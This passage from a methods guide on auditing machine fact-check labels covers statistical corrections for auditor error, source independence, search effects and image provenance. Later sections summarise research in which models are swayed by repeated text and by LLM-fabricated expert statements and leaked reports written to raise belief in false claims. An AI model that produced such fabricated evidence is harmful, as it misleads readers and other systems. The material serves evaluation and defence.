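Repairing only disputed labels can also inflate a machine's score if the auditor uses the repaired labels to score it. Suppose that a machine and the reference are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 true-or-false claims, and that they make the same mistake on 60. They disagree on 80 claims. Perfect auditors would find the machine wrong on 40 of these and the reference wrong on the other 40. After the repair, the machine scores 96%, although its real accuracy is 90%, because the 60 shared mistakes still count as correct.

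Seo and colleagues guarded against this by excluding the four models that had raised the disputes from the final ranking. Every remaining model still scored higher after the clean-up, which also removed the ambiguous items. OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4 on a measure that averages performance on the two labels. MiniCheck, a small model built for this task, fell from second to fifth in the ranking. Part of that fall may reflect shared errors, since the larger models are probably more similar than MiniCheck to the four that raised the disputes.

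Medical researchers call this practice discrepant resolution. When a new test and an established one disagree, they use a third test to decide the result, but they don't retest cases where the first two agree. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* singles out the practice as problematic. According to The Gray Sheet's *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff*, a trade report on the draft guidance, the agency considered it inadequate on its own for estimating the value of a new test against an imperfect standard.

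A more careful way to use the third opinion is to report it separately from the original results. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, researchers used a third test on the specimens behind 86 conflicting results. It matched the new panel in 55 cases and the established one in 31. The researchers did not change any original result, because the third test has errors of its own and they had used it only on disputes. An auditor of factual claims can likewise publish the score before and after adjudication, and can also check a random sample of the agreements.

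### Correcting for auditors' mistakes

The calculations so far assume that auditors are always right, but real auditors miss some wrong labels and flag some correct ones. If wrong labels are rare, false alarms can make up a large part of what auditors report, because there are so many correct labels to flag by mistake.

Two rates describe the auditors. Sensitivity is the share of wrong labels that they catch, and specificity is the share of correct labels that they pass. If the true error rate is θ, the rate they report will be:

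observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving this for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in the same way for machine judges:

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If auditors catch 80% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of correct labels, an observed error rate of 10% corresponds to a corrected rate of (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or 6.7%. In a set of 1,000 labels, 67 would be wrong and the auditors would catch 53 of them. They would also flag 47 of the 933 correct labels, so nearly half of the 100 reported errors would be false alarms.

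The corrected figure is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. At 2% instead of 5%, the same observed 10% becomes 10.3%, and at 8% it becomes 2.8%. An auditor usually estimates the two rates by hiding known-answer items among the others, and a small number of them isn't enough. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate when the two rates are themselves estimates:

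variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of audited labels, m₀ is the number of known-answer items with correct labels and m₁ is the number with wrong ones. With 300 audited labels and 100 known-answer items of each kind, the estimated error rate is 6.7% plus or minus 7.0 points, so the true rate could be close to zero. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so a better mix of known-answer items would contain mostly correct labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive a rule that suggests about 4.5 correct labels for each wrong one, which would reduce the margin to 6.3 points with the same 200 items.

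The correction also assumes that the two rates are the same for every claim. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The model had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% on 164 pairs with known answers, and the paper used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. The assumption is doubtful in an audit of contested claims, because the known answers tend to come from easier claims. Auditors who rarely raise a false alarm about an election count may do so much more often in a dispute over the word "ransom".

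### Combining a human sample with all the machine labels

An audit can also answer a question about the claims themselves, such as how many of the claims on a platform are false. The machine's labels cover every claim but may be biased. Human labels are more trustworthy but few. A method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed from older techniques in survey sampling uses both:

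estimate = machine's overall rate + average of (human label − machine label) in the audited sample

The estimated share of false claims is the machine's share plus the average difference between the auditors' labels and the machine's, where "false" counts as 1 and any other label as 0. Suppose a machine calls 30% of 10,000 claims false. Auditors then label another 300 claims, drawn at random from the same source. The machine called 90 of these false. The auditors reject 24 of those 90 labels and find 9 false claims that the machine missed. The average difference is (9 − 24) / 300, or −5 percentage points, so the estimate is 30% − 5 points = 25%.

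The auditors' own labels give the same 25%, since they call 75 of the 300 claims false. The advantage of the combined estimate is its smaller margin:

- human labels alone: 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 300) = 4.9 points
- combined: 1.96 × √(0.1075 / 300 + 0.21 / 10,000) = 3.8 points

In the second line, 0.1075 is the variance of the human-minus-machine differences and 0.21 is the variance of the machine's labels. Auditors working without the machine's labels would need to check about 495 claims to reach the same precision.

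An inaccurate machine can make the combined estimate less precise than the human-only estimate. If the auditors had reversed 75 of the machine's 300 labels instead of 33, with the same net difference of −5 points, the combined margin would be 5.7 points. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adjusting how much the machine's labels count. In the version that *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses, every machine label is multiplied by a weight λ, where 1 gives the original method and 0 gives the human-only estimate. A well-chosen λ keeps the variance of the combined estimate from exceeding that of the human-only estimate.

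Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the claims in question. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that its estimate becomes biased when the share of true and false claims in the audited sample differs from that in the whole, as it almost certainly does in a sample of disputes. A stratified sample is fine if each group is weighted by its true size. Developers also must not have used the 300 audited claims to adjust the system, or the differences between its labels and the human labels will look too small. The method treats the human labels as correct, so auditors who raise many false alarms will bias this estimate as well.

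One alternative is to use human labels only to measure the machine's sensitivity and specificity, and then apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to the machine's labels. This method tolerates a change in the share of false claims, as long as the machine's two rates stay the same, but it requires a much more accurate machine. According to Lee, Zeng and colleagues' formula, it has a smaller margin of error than human checking alone only if the machine is right at least 85% of the time on both true and false claims. That threshold applies in the best case, where half the claims are false, and it rises to about 93% if only one claim in ten is false. None of the seven models they tested was accurate enough when comparing chatbot answers, although one was accurate enough on an easier task. An auditor with a small budget and a mediocre machine may do better to ignore the machine's labels and have people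 check a random sample.

### Error rates by label and by topic

A single error rate doesn't show what kind of mistakes a system makes. In an October 2026 audit, for example, Amatya and colleagues checked whether they could trust scores from VeriScore, a program that extracts claims from an answer and labels each as supported or unsupported after a web search. They were using it to test training methods meant to make language models more factual. Two of the researchers independently labelled the same 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's labels, using only the evidence provided.

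When both auditors agreed on a label, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones, a difference that the overall agreement of 84% doesn't show. A reader could therefore rely on the "supported" labels, but about one in three "unsupported" labels was wrong.

The researchers deliberately drew equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, which is not the usual mix, so 84% is also not an estimate of how often VeriScore is right in normal use. VeriScore labelled 12.0 of 27.6 claims per answer as supported, or 43%, in the biographies written by the untrained model, and 68% in that model's answers to general requests for facts. If the confirmation rates of 97% for supported labels and 65% for unsupported ones held for both kinds of text, VeriScore would be right on about 79% of the claims in biographies and 87% of those in general answers, solely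 because the mix of labels differs.

The same two rates also change the estimate of how many of the model's claims are well supported. The auditors thought 97% of the "supported" claims and 35% of the "unsupported" claims were supported, which raises the share of well-supported claims in the biographies from 43% to about 62%. Amatya and colleagues likewise conclude that VeriScore's figures are, if anything, too low.

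These adjusted figures are rough. Both auditors gave a verdict on 261 of the 300 claims and agreed on 203, and the 97% and 65% apply only to those 203. They exclude the claims on which the auditors disagreed, which were probably the most contested. The auditors could also answer that the evidence did not settle the matter, which counted as "unsupported", so a confirmed "unsupported" label does not mean that the claim is false. The researchers also balanced the sample on a second label, whether the claim was relevant to the request, and an exact estimate would have to correct for that too.

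The error rates also changed when the software used different evidence. For the biographies, the auditors also judged labels that the software had based on Wikipedia passages, and confirmed 76% of the "supported" labels and 78% of the "unsupported" ones. An auditor therefore can't assume that an error rate still holds when the system, label or evidence changes.

The topic matters just as much, because a correction for judging errors that works in one subject can be useless in another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models judge answers to exam questions and scored them by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When Mistral Large judged the answers of Gemma 3, a small model, it scored 0.40 in mathematics and 0.09 in biology, and the biology result was compatible with guessing. Mistral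 Large scored higher in biology, at 0.38, when it judged another model's answers. Because the Rogan-Gladen correction divides by this score, a score of 0.09 multiplies the margin of error by about eleven.

An auditor who reports rates by label must sample every label. If people check only the claims that a machine labeled false, they will never see the false claims that it labeled true. For example, in a set of 1,000 claims, 200 of them false, a machine might flag 150 of the false claims and 50 true ones. An audit of only the 200 flagged claims would correctly show that three quarters of the flags are right. But the machine's sensitivity would appear to be 100% instead of 75%, because the sample leaves out the false claims it missed. Its specificity would appear to be zero instead of 94%, because every true claim in the sample was wrongly flagged.

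When a test's result determines whether anyone checks it, the outcome is what medical statisticians call verification bias. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* found this bias in two studies of a police test for identifying drivers on drugs. Researchers in those studies had ordered toxicology tests only for people who failed the police test, so they could not learn how many drug users had passed it.

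Reporting error rates for each combination of label and topic requires a larger sample or fewer groups. Four labels and five topics make 20 groups, which leaves 15 checks for each in an audit of 300. At an error rate of 10%, the margin of error for a group of 15 is about 15 points, which is too wide to be useful. Two groups of 150 would have margins of 4.8 points each. The auditor should therefore choose a few groups before seeing any results, based on which errors would do the most harm. If a system answers "conflicting evidence" on 3% of claims, a random sample of 300 will contain only about nine such labels. An auditor interested in contested claims should therefore sample that label separately, and may be able to check every instance of it.

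## Checking sources and whether they are independent

A label such as "supported" depends on the pages the machine found, and ten pages can all repeat one press release. An auditor has to work out where the information originated and how many sources obtained it independently. Testing a claim against several independent sources is called source triangulation.

### The routine

1. Identify who makes the claim. Write down the person or organisation behind it as well as the site that carries it. If a newspaper quotes a minister, the minister is the source.
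2. Read laterally about them. Leave their page and look up what others say about who they are, who pays them and how reliable they have been.
3. Find the original source. Follow links and references back to the earliest document or witness. (Images, quotations and numbers need extra techniques, which the next section covers.)
4. List everyone who confirms the claim. Add anyone who was in a position to know and denied it or said nothing.
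5. Trace how each of them came to know. They may have seen the event, held the document or simply read about it elsewhere.
6. Count independent lines of evidence. All the sources that depend on the same document or witness make up one line.

Suppose a machine labels the claim "the city will close its maternity ward in June" as supported and cites five pages.

| Page | How it came to know | Line |
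|---|---|---|
| Local newspaper | A reporter read a leaked budget draft | A |
| National news site | Rewrote the local newspaper's story | A |
| Campaign group's post | Links to the national site | A |
| Radio station | Interviewed a nurse who had seen the same draft | A |
| Union newsletter | Union officials heard managers announce the closure | B |

The label has five citations but only two lines of evidence. The radio interview is the easiest to miscount, because both the outlet and the witness are new. The nurse helps show that the draft is real, but she knows no more than the newspaper about whether managers will carry it out.

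This routine helps when evidence is missing or contradictory. It can't settle a dispute over meaning, such as the one over "ransom".

### How fact-checkers judge an unfamiliar website

The best-known evidence for lateral reading comes from a small observational study. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) compared 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 first-year undergraduates at Stanford. Participants thought aloud as they worked on live websites, and they could search anywhere. They did six tasks in about 45 minutes, and the paper reports three of them.

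In the first task, participants had up to five minutes each to judge two websites as sources on bullying. One belonged to the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members. The other belonged to the American College of Pediatricians, a group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The second task was to evaluate an article on minimumwage.com. The site says it is a project of the Employment Policies Institute, a "nonprofit research organization", but a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels created both the site and the institute. In the third task, participants had five minutes to find out who paid the legal costs of nine students who had sued California over teacher tenure. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur.

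| Result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the College (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Describing the Academy (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Evaluating minimumwage.com, before any hint (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Found the firm behind minimumwage.com | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Naming and verifying who paid for the lawsuit (0 to 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Average time to name the payer | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

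All ten fact-checkers thought the Academy was more reliable, while half the historians wouldn't choose and 60% of the students preferred the College. The fact-checkers left the College's page after 32 seconds on average. One left after eight seconds, searched for the organisation's name and read about the split on Wikipedia. When he came back to the article, he recognised its advice that "no group should be singled out" as a reference to pupils who are gay or belong to ethnic minorities, and said he would have missed this if he had only read the page.

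The historians and students mostly stayed on the site and judged it by its appearance. Seven historians commented on the article's references, which they took as a sign of quality, and students praised the layout and the lack of advertisements. Searching also took skill. One historian tried to investigate minimumwage.com but typed its name as separate words, without quotation marks, and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating.

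The lawsuit task is an exception, because the fact-checkers were the slowest to answer. They spent longer on the search results before clicking, and they were more likely to confirm the name in a reliable newspaper. One historian went straight to the original court brief and read it for nearly three minutes, although it never mentioned Welch. Original documents matter, but an auditor who looks through the search results first has a better idea of which document could answer the question.

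With groups this small, the exact percentages mean little. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%. Two of the historians also worked much like the fact-checkers. Wineburg called the participants "the opposite of a random sample" in Stanford News' *Stanford scholars observe 'experts' to see how they evaluate the credibility*. The researchers chose the websites and set the time limits, and finding out who is behind a website is closer to a fact-checker's daily work than to a historian's. The study is good evidence that the method works quickly on sites that obscure who runs them, but weaker evidence about how much better fact-checkers are in general.

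The researchers also decided which answers were correct, and one of the organisations they judged disputes their decision. The American College of Pediatricians (2023) objected that the authors were biased, that the paper had not been peer-reviewed, and that the two groups who read the texts closely had reached different conclusions from the group that looked for opinions online. The College is an interested party, and the fact-checkers also did best on the two tasks that did not involve it. Wineburg and McGrew later published a shortened version of the paper in the journal *Teachers College Record*.

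The last part of the objection is valid. The scoring measured whether participants described the organisations correctly, not whether the statements in the organisations' articles were true. Lateral reading therefore helps an auditor decide how far to trust a source's word, but a bad reputation doesn't make a source's claims false. An advocacy group, for example, can publish an accurate statistic.

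### Why copies add so little

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much each new source should change an auditor's mind. In its simplest form, it uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after a report = odds before × (chance of the report if the claim is true / chance of the report if it is false)

Suppose a claim starts with a 30% chance of being true, so the odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. Each source is four times likelier to report the claim if it is true than if it is false. One report then raises the odds to 1.71, a probability of 63%. The effect of two more reports depends on where they came from:

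- three independent sources: 0.43 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 27.4, or 96%
- one source and two copies of it: 0.43 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 1.71, or 63%

The copies multiply the odds by 1 because they would have repeated the first report whether or not it was true.

Many sources are only partly independent. Suppose the second and third outlets rewrite the first report, but each makes a phone call before publishing and, as a result, drops a third of false stories and no true ones. Each outlet is then 1 / (2/3) = 1.5 times as likely to repeat a true report as a false one. The odds that the report is true become 0.43 × 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.86, a probability of 79%. The auditor can treat such outlets as some additional evidence, but much less than if they had found the story themselves.

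A source's silence can also be evidence against a claim. If an independent source would report a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, its silence multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.2 / 0.8, or a quarter. Two independent confirmations and one such silence leave the claim 63% likely to be true, the same as after a single confirmation. An auditor who lists only confirming sources will miss this evidence.

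Lateral reading helps the auditor judge whether a source merits the factor of four. An outlet that prints anything damaging to its opponents, true or false, has a factor close to 1, and three such outlets would leave the claim's probability at about 30% even if they were independent. Three independent sources with a factor of two would raise it to 77%. Nobody knows these factors precisely for real sources, so the auditor should use the calculation to compare bodies of evidence rather than to publish a probability.

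### Circular reporting

In circular reporting, several sources appear to confirm a claim that they all took from the same place. In the strictest form, the original source later cites a copy of its own claim as proof.

Wineburg and McGrew describe a case from October 2010, when the Washington Post reported that a fourth-grade textbook, *Our Virginia: Past and Present*, claimed that thousands of African Americans had fought for the Confederacy, including two battalions under General Stonewall Jackson. No evidence supports this. Jackson died in May 1863, and the only Confederate document that addresses drafting Black soldiers dates from the last weeks of the war in 1865. The textbook's author said she had done her research on the internet, and her sources included the website of the Sons of Confederate Veterans, a group that honours Confederate soldiers.

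Anyone who then found the claim on that website and in a school textbook could have counted two sources, one of them apparently educational, even though the textbook had copied the claim from websites. The sourcing would have become circular if a website had then cited the textbook.

Chains like this are common even when the claim is true. One of the fact-checkers who investigated minimumwage.com found a page on SourceWatch, a site about lobbying groups, which quoted a New York Times reporter who had visited the Employment Policies Institute and seen no sign that it had an office. The page's citation led to a National Public Radio story about the same visit. SourceWatch, the radio story and the reporter therefore count as one source, though a good one because the reporter had been there himself. Professional fact-checks can depend on one another in the same way. For example, PolitiFact cited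 Snopes on the rapper DMX.

### When searching makes people more credulous

Telling an auditor to search for a claim is not enough. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked thousands of Americans to judge popular news articles, most of them within two or three days of publication. The reference label for each article was the most common verdict from a panel of professional fact-checkers.

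In the first of five experiments, Aslett and colleagues encouraged a random half of the participants to search online before rating an article. Searching made people 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched online and judged it again. Of those who had correctly rated a false article as false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false. The effect was about the same when other people judged these articles months later, and in a fourth experiment on articles about Covid. The researchers estimate that searching increased belief in false or misleading articles by about 20% overall.

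In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results. The increase in belief was 10.7 points overall and appeared among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites. People who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched. The researchers did not assign the results at random, so this comparison is consistent with bad results causing the belief but doesn't prove it.

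The wording of a search strongly affected its results. When people pasted in the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Excluding the article itself from the results, the figures were still 57% and 18%. For an article warning of an "engineered famine", 63% of searches containing that phrase returned an unreliable site, while searches containing "famine" without "engineered" never did. Reliable outlets rarely use such a phrase, so searching for it returns mainly sites that share the story. Low-quality outlets often reuse one another's stories, and a searcher can mistake these copies for confirmation.

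Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 points in the fifth. It raised belief in false articles by less, so it made people more inclined to believe what they had read, not simply worse at telling true from false. This effect was particularly strong for true articles from little-known sites.

The exact figures may not apply to an audit, because the data come from late 2019 to late 2021, search engines have changed since, and the participants were not trained auditors. The fact-checkers also agreed only modestly with one another, with a kappa of 0.42. When the researchers kept only false articles whose label would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind, the effect pointed the same way but was no longer statistically significant in two of the four experiments they rechecked.

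*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, a smaller study, found the opposite. Its 104 participants rated misleading videos before and after searching online, and the average credibility rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The topic alone can't explain the difference, since Aslett and colleagues also found an increase for articles about Covid. The YouTube viewers already distrusted the videos, which may have affected what they looked for. Because searching can help or harm, an auditor should search for the underlying event in neutral words and leave out the claim's distinctive phrases.

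### Citations that match the answer

Chat assistants make these searches automatically, and many audits check only whether the cited page supports the answer. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (October 2025), Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues tested separately whether the page was reliable. They put 100 claims that fact-checkers had already debunked or otherwise examined to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat, wording each claim in six ways. Some wordings took the point of view of a neutral checker and others that of a user who believed the claim.

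| Assistant | Cited sources rated credible | Statements that match any cited source | Conversations that cite a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86% | 86% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80% | 74% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 85% | 15% |

GPT-5's answers matched the sources they cited almost as often as Perplexity's did, but GPT-5 cited disinformation sites in about four times as many conversations. An audit that checked only whether answers matched their sources would have missed this difference.

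Only about 1% to 2% of each assistant's cited sources were rated unreliable, and other sources usually supported the answer as well. But the failures were concentrated, so a few answers can depend almost entirely on propaganda even when the average is low. In Qwen Chat answers that cited at least one unreliable source, about 60% of the factual statements matched such sources. On the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation pages, roughly three quarters of them linked to Russian propaganda outlets.

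The method has gaps in how it rated sources and how it checked statements against them. The reliability ratings came mostly from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, and the researchers left unrated sites out of the credibility figures. A language model decided whether each statement matched its source, and no person checked its decisions. The claims came from published fact-checks, and fact-checking sites supplied between 16% and 35% of the citations. New claims have no fact-check to find, so the assistants would probably do worse on them. All four systems have since changed or been replaced, but a newer system's statement can still match a source that is unreliable.

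### How models weigh sources that disagree

A model that finds contradictory pages has to decide which to believe. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied that choice in 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They took fictional people, buildings and companies from an existing collection called NeoQA, so that the models couldn't already know the answers, and made conflicting versions by changing one detail at a time. Each model saw two tables that disagreed on a detail such as a date of birth, and chose between the two values. The researchers measured how much the choice moved when they named the sources:

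source preference = probability of answer A with sources named − probability of answer A without them

If a model chose A 50% of the time without sources and 65% of the time when A came from a government office and B from a social media user, its preference for the office would be 15 percentage points. Most models favoured government sources over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with more readers and social media accounts with more followers.

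Repetition overturned this ranking. The researchers set one government table against information from social media in three ways:

| Social media evidence | Average change in preference | Which source the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| One user's table, shown twice | 30.0 points | Social media |
| Identical tables from two users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 points | Government |

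By the arithmetic above, showing the same user's table again should change nothing. Two independent users should count for more than one, and should count the same whether their names appear on one table or two. The models did nearly the reverse, choosing mainly by how often the text appeared. Telling them to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped but often did not restore the original ranking. Giving one small model extra training and a similar instruction removed up to 79% of the repetition effect.

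The models tested were mostly older, fairly small ones that had to choose without reasoning step by step, so the effect may differ in size in the largest current systems. The situation is realistic, though, because search results often include several pages with the same text.

Real web pages raise a similar problem. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, collected 611 claims for which Google returned both supporting and refuting pages. One method had a model judge each passage separately and then took a majority vote. It was right about 80% of the time, but 80% of the claims were false, so calling every claim false would have done about as well. Majority voting scored only 46 out of 100 on a measure that gives true and false claims equal weight.

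Compared with asking each model for a direct answer, adding a description of each outlet beside its passage raised that score slightly, from 66 to 69 for Llama 3.1 and from 71 to 73 for Mistral. Removing unreliable outlets before the model read anything hardly helped, and Ge and colleagues point out that it can remove useful counter-evidence. Human judgement was also unreliable. Annotators rated about 70% of the misleading news sources that Media Bias/Fact Check considered unreliable as trustworthy. In a small test with four researchers and 20 claims, people were right only about half the time, with or without background on the outlets.

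Someone who wants to mislead a model can also invent the evidence. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write false claims based on real news articles, then fabricate support for them, such as expert statements and leaked reports. One copy of the model drafted the evidence, a second checked it against well-known facts, and a third rewrote it to remove any conflicts. Seven models then rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5.

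The fabricated evidence raised belief in false claims by 93% on average. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.9 to 3.9 when the evidence had been through three rounds of rewriting. Evidence from an earlier, cruder method lowered it slightly, to 1.7. Higher ratings would have been reasonable if the experts and reports had existed, so the models' error was treating them as real. People would probably have trouble spotting the fabrications too, since human experts judged 89.5% of the evidence credible. The study supplied the evidence directly, so it doesn't show how often a search would turn up anything like it.

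### What to recheck in a machine's label

To guard against fabricated evidence, the auditor has to look outside the documents the machine used. If the label depends on an expert's statement, the auditor should confirm through the expert's employer or earlier work that the person exists, and then find where the statement first appeared. Reading the evidence more closely is unlikely to help, because whoever fabricated it may have removed every visible flaw.

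When cited pages repeat the same claim, the auditor groups them by origin, as in the maternity-ward example, and asks whether the label would still follow if each group counted once. Where the system allows it, the auditor can test this by running it again with only one page from each group. If the label changes, it probably depended on the copies, but the auditor should also repeat the original run, since some systems give different answers to the same input.

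The auditor should also run a new search instead of only opening the machine's citations. The machine may have searched using the claim's wording and missed pages that describe the event differently. The new search should include the names of people and institutions that would have known if the claim were true, because their denial or silence won't appear among the supporting citations.

The fact-checkers in Wineburg and McGrew's study took an average of 3 minutes 25 seconds to find out who was behind minimumwage.com. At that pace, checking one source for each of 300 labels would take about 17 hours. It therefore makes sense to start with the citations that are essential to the verdict, and to trace the others only if those fail.

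For each label, the auditor should record the number of citations, the number of independent lines of evidence and the page where each line begins. If a "supported" label depends on a single unreliable line, the auditor should mark it as a failure of evidence, even if the claim could still be true. The correct label may then be "not enough evidence", since calling the claim false would require evidence against it.

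## Checking where images, quotations and numbers come from

A real photograph, an accurate quotation or a correct figure can still mislead if someone attaches it to the wrong event, speaker or quantity. Auditors catch this with a provenance check, which means tracing the item to where it first appeared and finding out what it showed there.

### Chatbots' mistakes about images

In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking chatbots about the claims it was checking, just before it published each article. A reporter wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask and sent it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. Over the first five months, Full Fact logged 39 major errors, many of them about pictures and video.

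These errors don't give an error rate, because Full Fact's description of the test doesn't include the total number of questions. Thirty-nine errors would be alarming in 100 answers and fairly reassuring in 5,000. The list is more useful as a guide to what can go wrong:

- Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real.
- Grok said that a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia showed Tel Aviv under Iranian missile attack.
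- Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake and called real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated.
- ChatGPT said that a clip of a fire near Glasgow Central Station matched footage from Tel Aviv, and supplied the Israeli outlet, the date and the street.

ChatGPT's answer about the Glasgow fire is the hardest for an auditor to handle because it looks like a finished provenance check. The auditor can find the mistake only by looking for the Israeli footage and comparing it with the clip.

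OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had sent links to social media posts instead of the image files. Google said that the Gemini models tested were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. The retest is weak evidence because Google ran it after Full Fact got in touch, when Gemini could find the published fact-checks, which several chatbots had already cited when correcting themselves. OpenAI's point about links is stronger. A model that can't open an image can use only the text around it, so some of the errors may show how readily a model accepts a caption. An audit should record whether the model received the file, a link or a description.

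### Five questions about an image or video

Professional fact-checkers investigate five things about an image or video, which Kekatos and colleagues list as provenance, source, date, location and motivation.

| Question | What the auditor does | What counts as an answer | What can stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance: is this the original? | Searches with the picture itself, or with several frames of a video, for older and fuller copies | The earliest copy, ideally from the person who made it | Whether someone deleted an older copy or never posted it |
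| Source: who made it? | Contacts the uploader and asks for the original file and other shots | A named person who was in a position to take the picture and can supply the file | Whether that person is telling the truth |
| Date: when? | Notes the earliest upload, then looks for weather, posters or events in the picture | A latest possible date from the upload and an earliest one from the contents | The exact day, if the two are far apart |
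| Location: where? | Compares buildings, roads and signs with maps and other photographs | Several fixed features in the right positions relative to one another | Scenes without distinctive features |
| Motivation: why did someone make or share it? | Reads the account's other posts and finds out who runs it or pays for it | A stated purpose or a consistent pattern of posts | The private motive, which the auditor can only infer |

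Searching for the source of a clip is better at refuting a claim about it than at confirming one. Full Fact's *Culture & Society* page mentions an old video of Dubai airport that people shared as footage of recent attacks on the airport in Riyadh. One older copy is enough to show that a clip like this isn't recent. If the search finds none, the clip may be new, or the older copies may be private.

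An auditor dating an event also looks for other traces it should have left. Full Fact's *AI-generated protest video shared thousands of times online* reports that large marches with similar flags took place in London in September 2025 and May 2026, but that the checkers found no evidence of one in the few weeks before the check. That lack of evidence counts against the video, because a march of thousands through a British city would almost certainly be reported. It would count for little against a video of a scuffle in a village, which could easily go unreported.

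Comparing a video with the real location can expose a fake that shows recognisable landmarks in the wrong places. Full Fact's *Video showing thousands of people at London protest is AI fake* describes a video of a crowd outside the Houses of Parliament in which Westminster Bridge and some buildings did not match their real positions.

Motivation is the least certain of the five. Full Fact investigated a large number of AI-generated pictures on Facebook with flattering, invented stories about politicians. In one case, commenters praised a politician for his compassion towards animals. An auditor who expects political fakes to attack someone would miss these. Knowing the motive also doesn't settle whether a picture is real, since campaigners share real photographs too.

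Full Fact's *Video of large anti-immigration protest in London* examines a clip of a crowd on Westminster Bridge under a slogan about stopping migrant boats. Google's watermark detector found a mark in both the picture and the sound, and one Welsh flag had a red triangle instead of a dragon. This established that someone had used AI, but not where the scene came from. Full Fact later added that many details match a Getty Images photograph of a real protest in September 2025. The Facebook profile that shared the clip had the words "Reimagined by AI" in an image on its own page, but someone who saw only the post could easily miss them.

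The correct label for this video depends on the claim. "This is real footage" is false, but "A large protest took place in London in September 2025" is true regardless of the video. The post's caption said that people "are taking to the streets", which would need evidence of a current march. A machine that labels the post "false" just because the video was made with AI hasn't identified which of these claims the label applies to.

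### Signed records

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) developed a standard that lets a camera or editing program attach a signed history to a file. The coalition's members include Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Adobe and Amazon. The camera or program writes a manifest, a record of how it made or changed the file, adds a short code calculated from the file's contents, and signs the record with a secret key. A validator later checks the signature and recalculates the code. If someone has altered the file without adding a new signed record, the codes won't match.

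TV Technology's *The AI Dilemma* explains that a positive result means the manifest belongs to this file, the file still matches it, and the signer made certain statements about the file's history. It doesn't prove that those statements are true, that nothing happened before the first signature, or that anyone should trust the signer. For example, a photograph of a staged event can have a valid record.

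The record can also be forged. Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, published an AI-generated image that a validator accepts as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app. Someone who gains full control of an Android phone can make it sign files that never came from its camera. He chose Android because Google's app has the highest security rating that the standard's testing programme currently defines. A valid record from a phone is therefore still good evidence when nobody had much reason to forge it, but it is weaker evidence for a picture that could swing an election.

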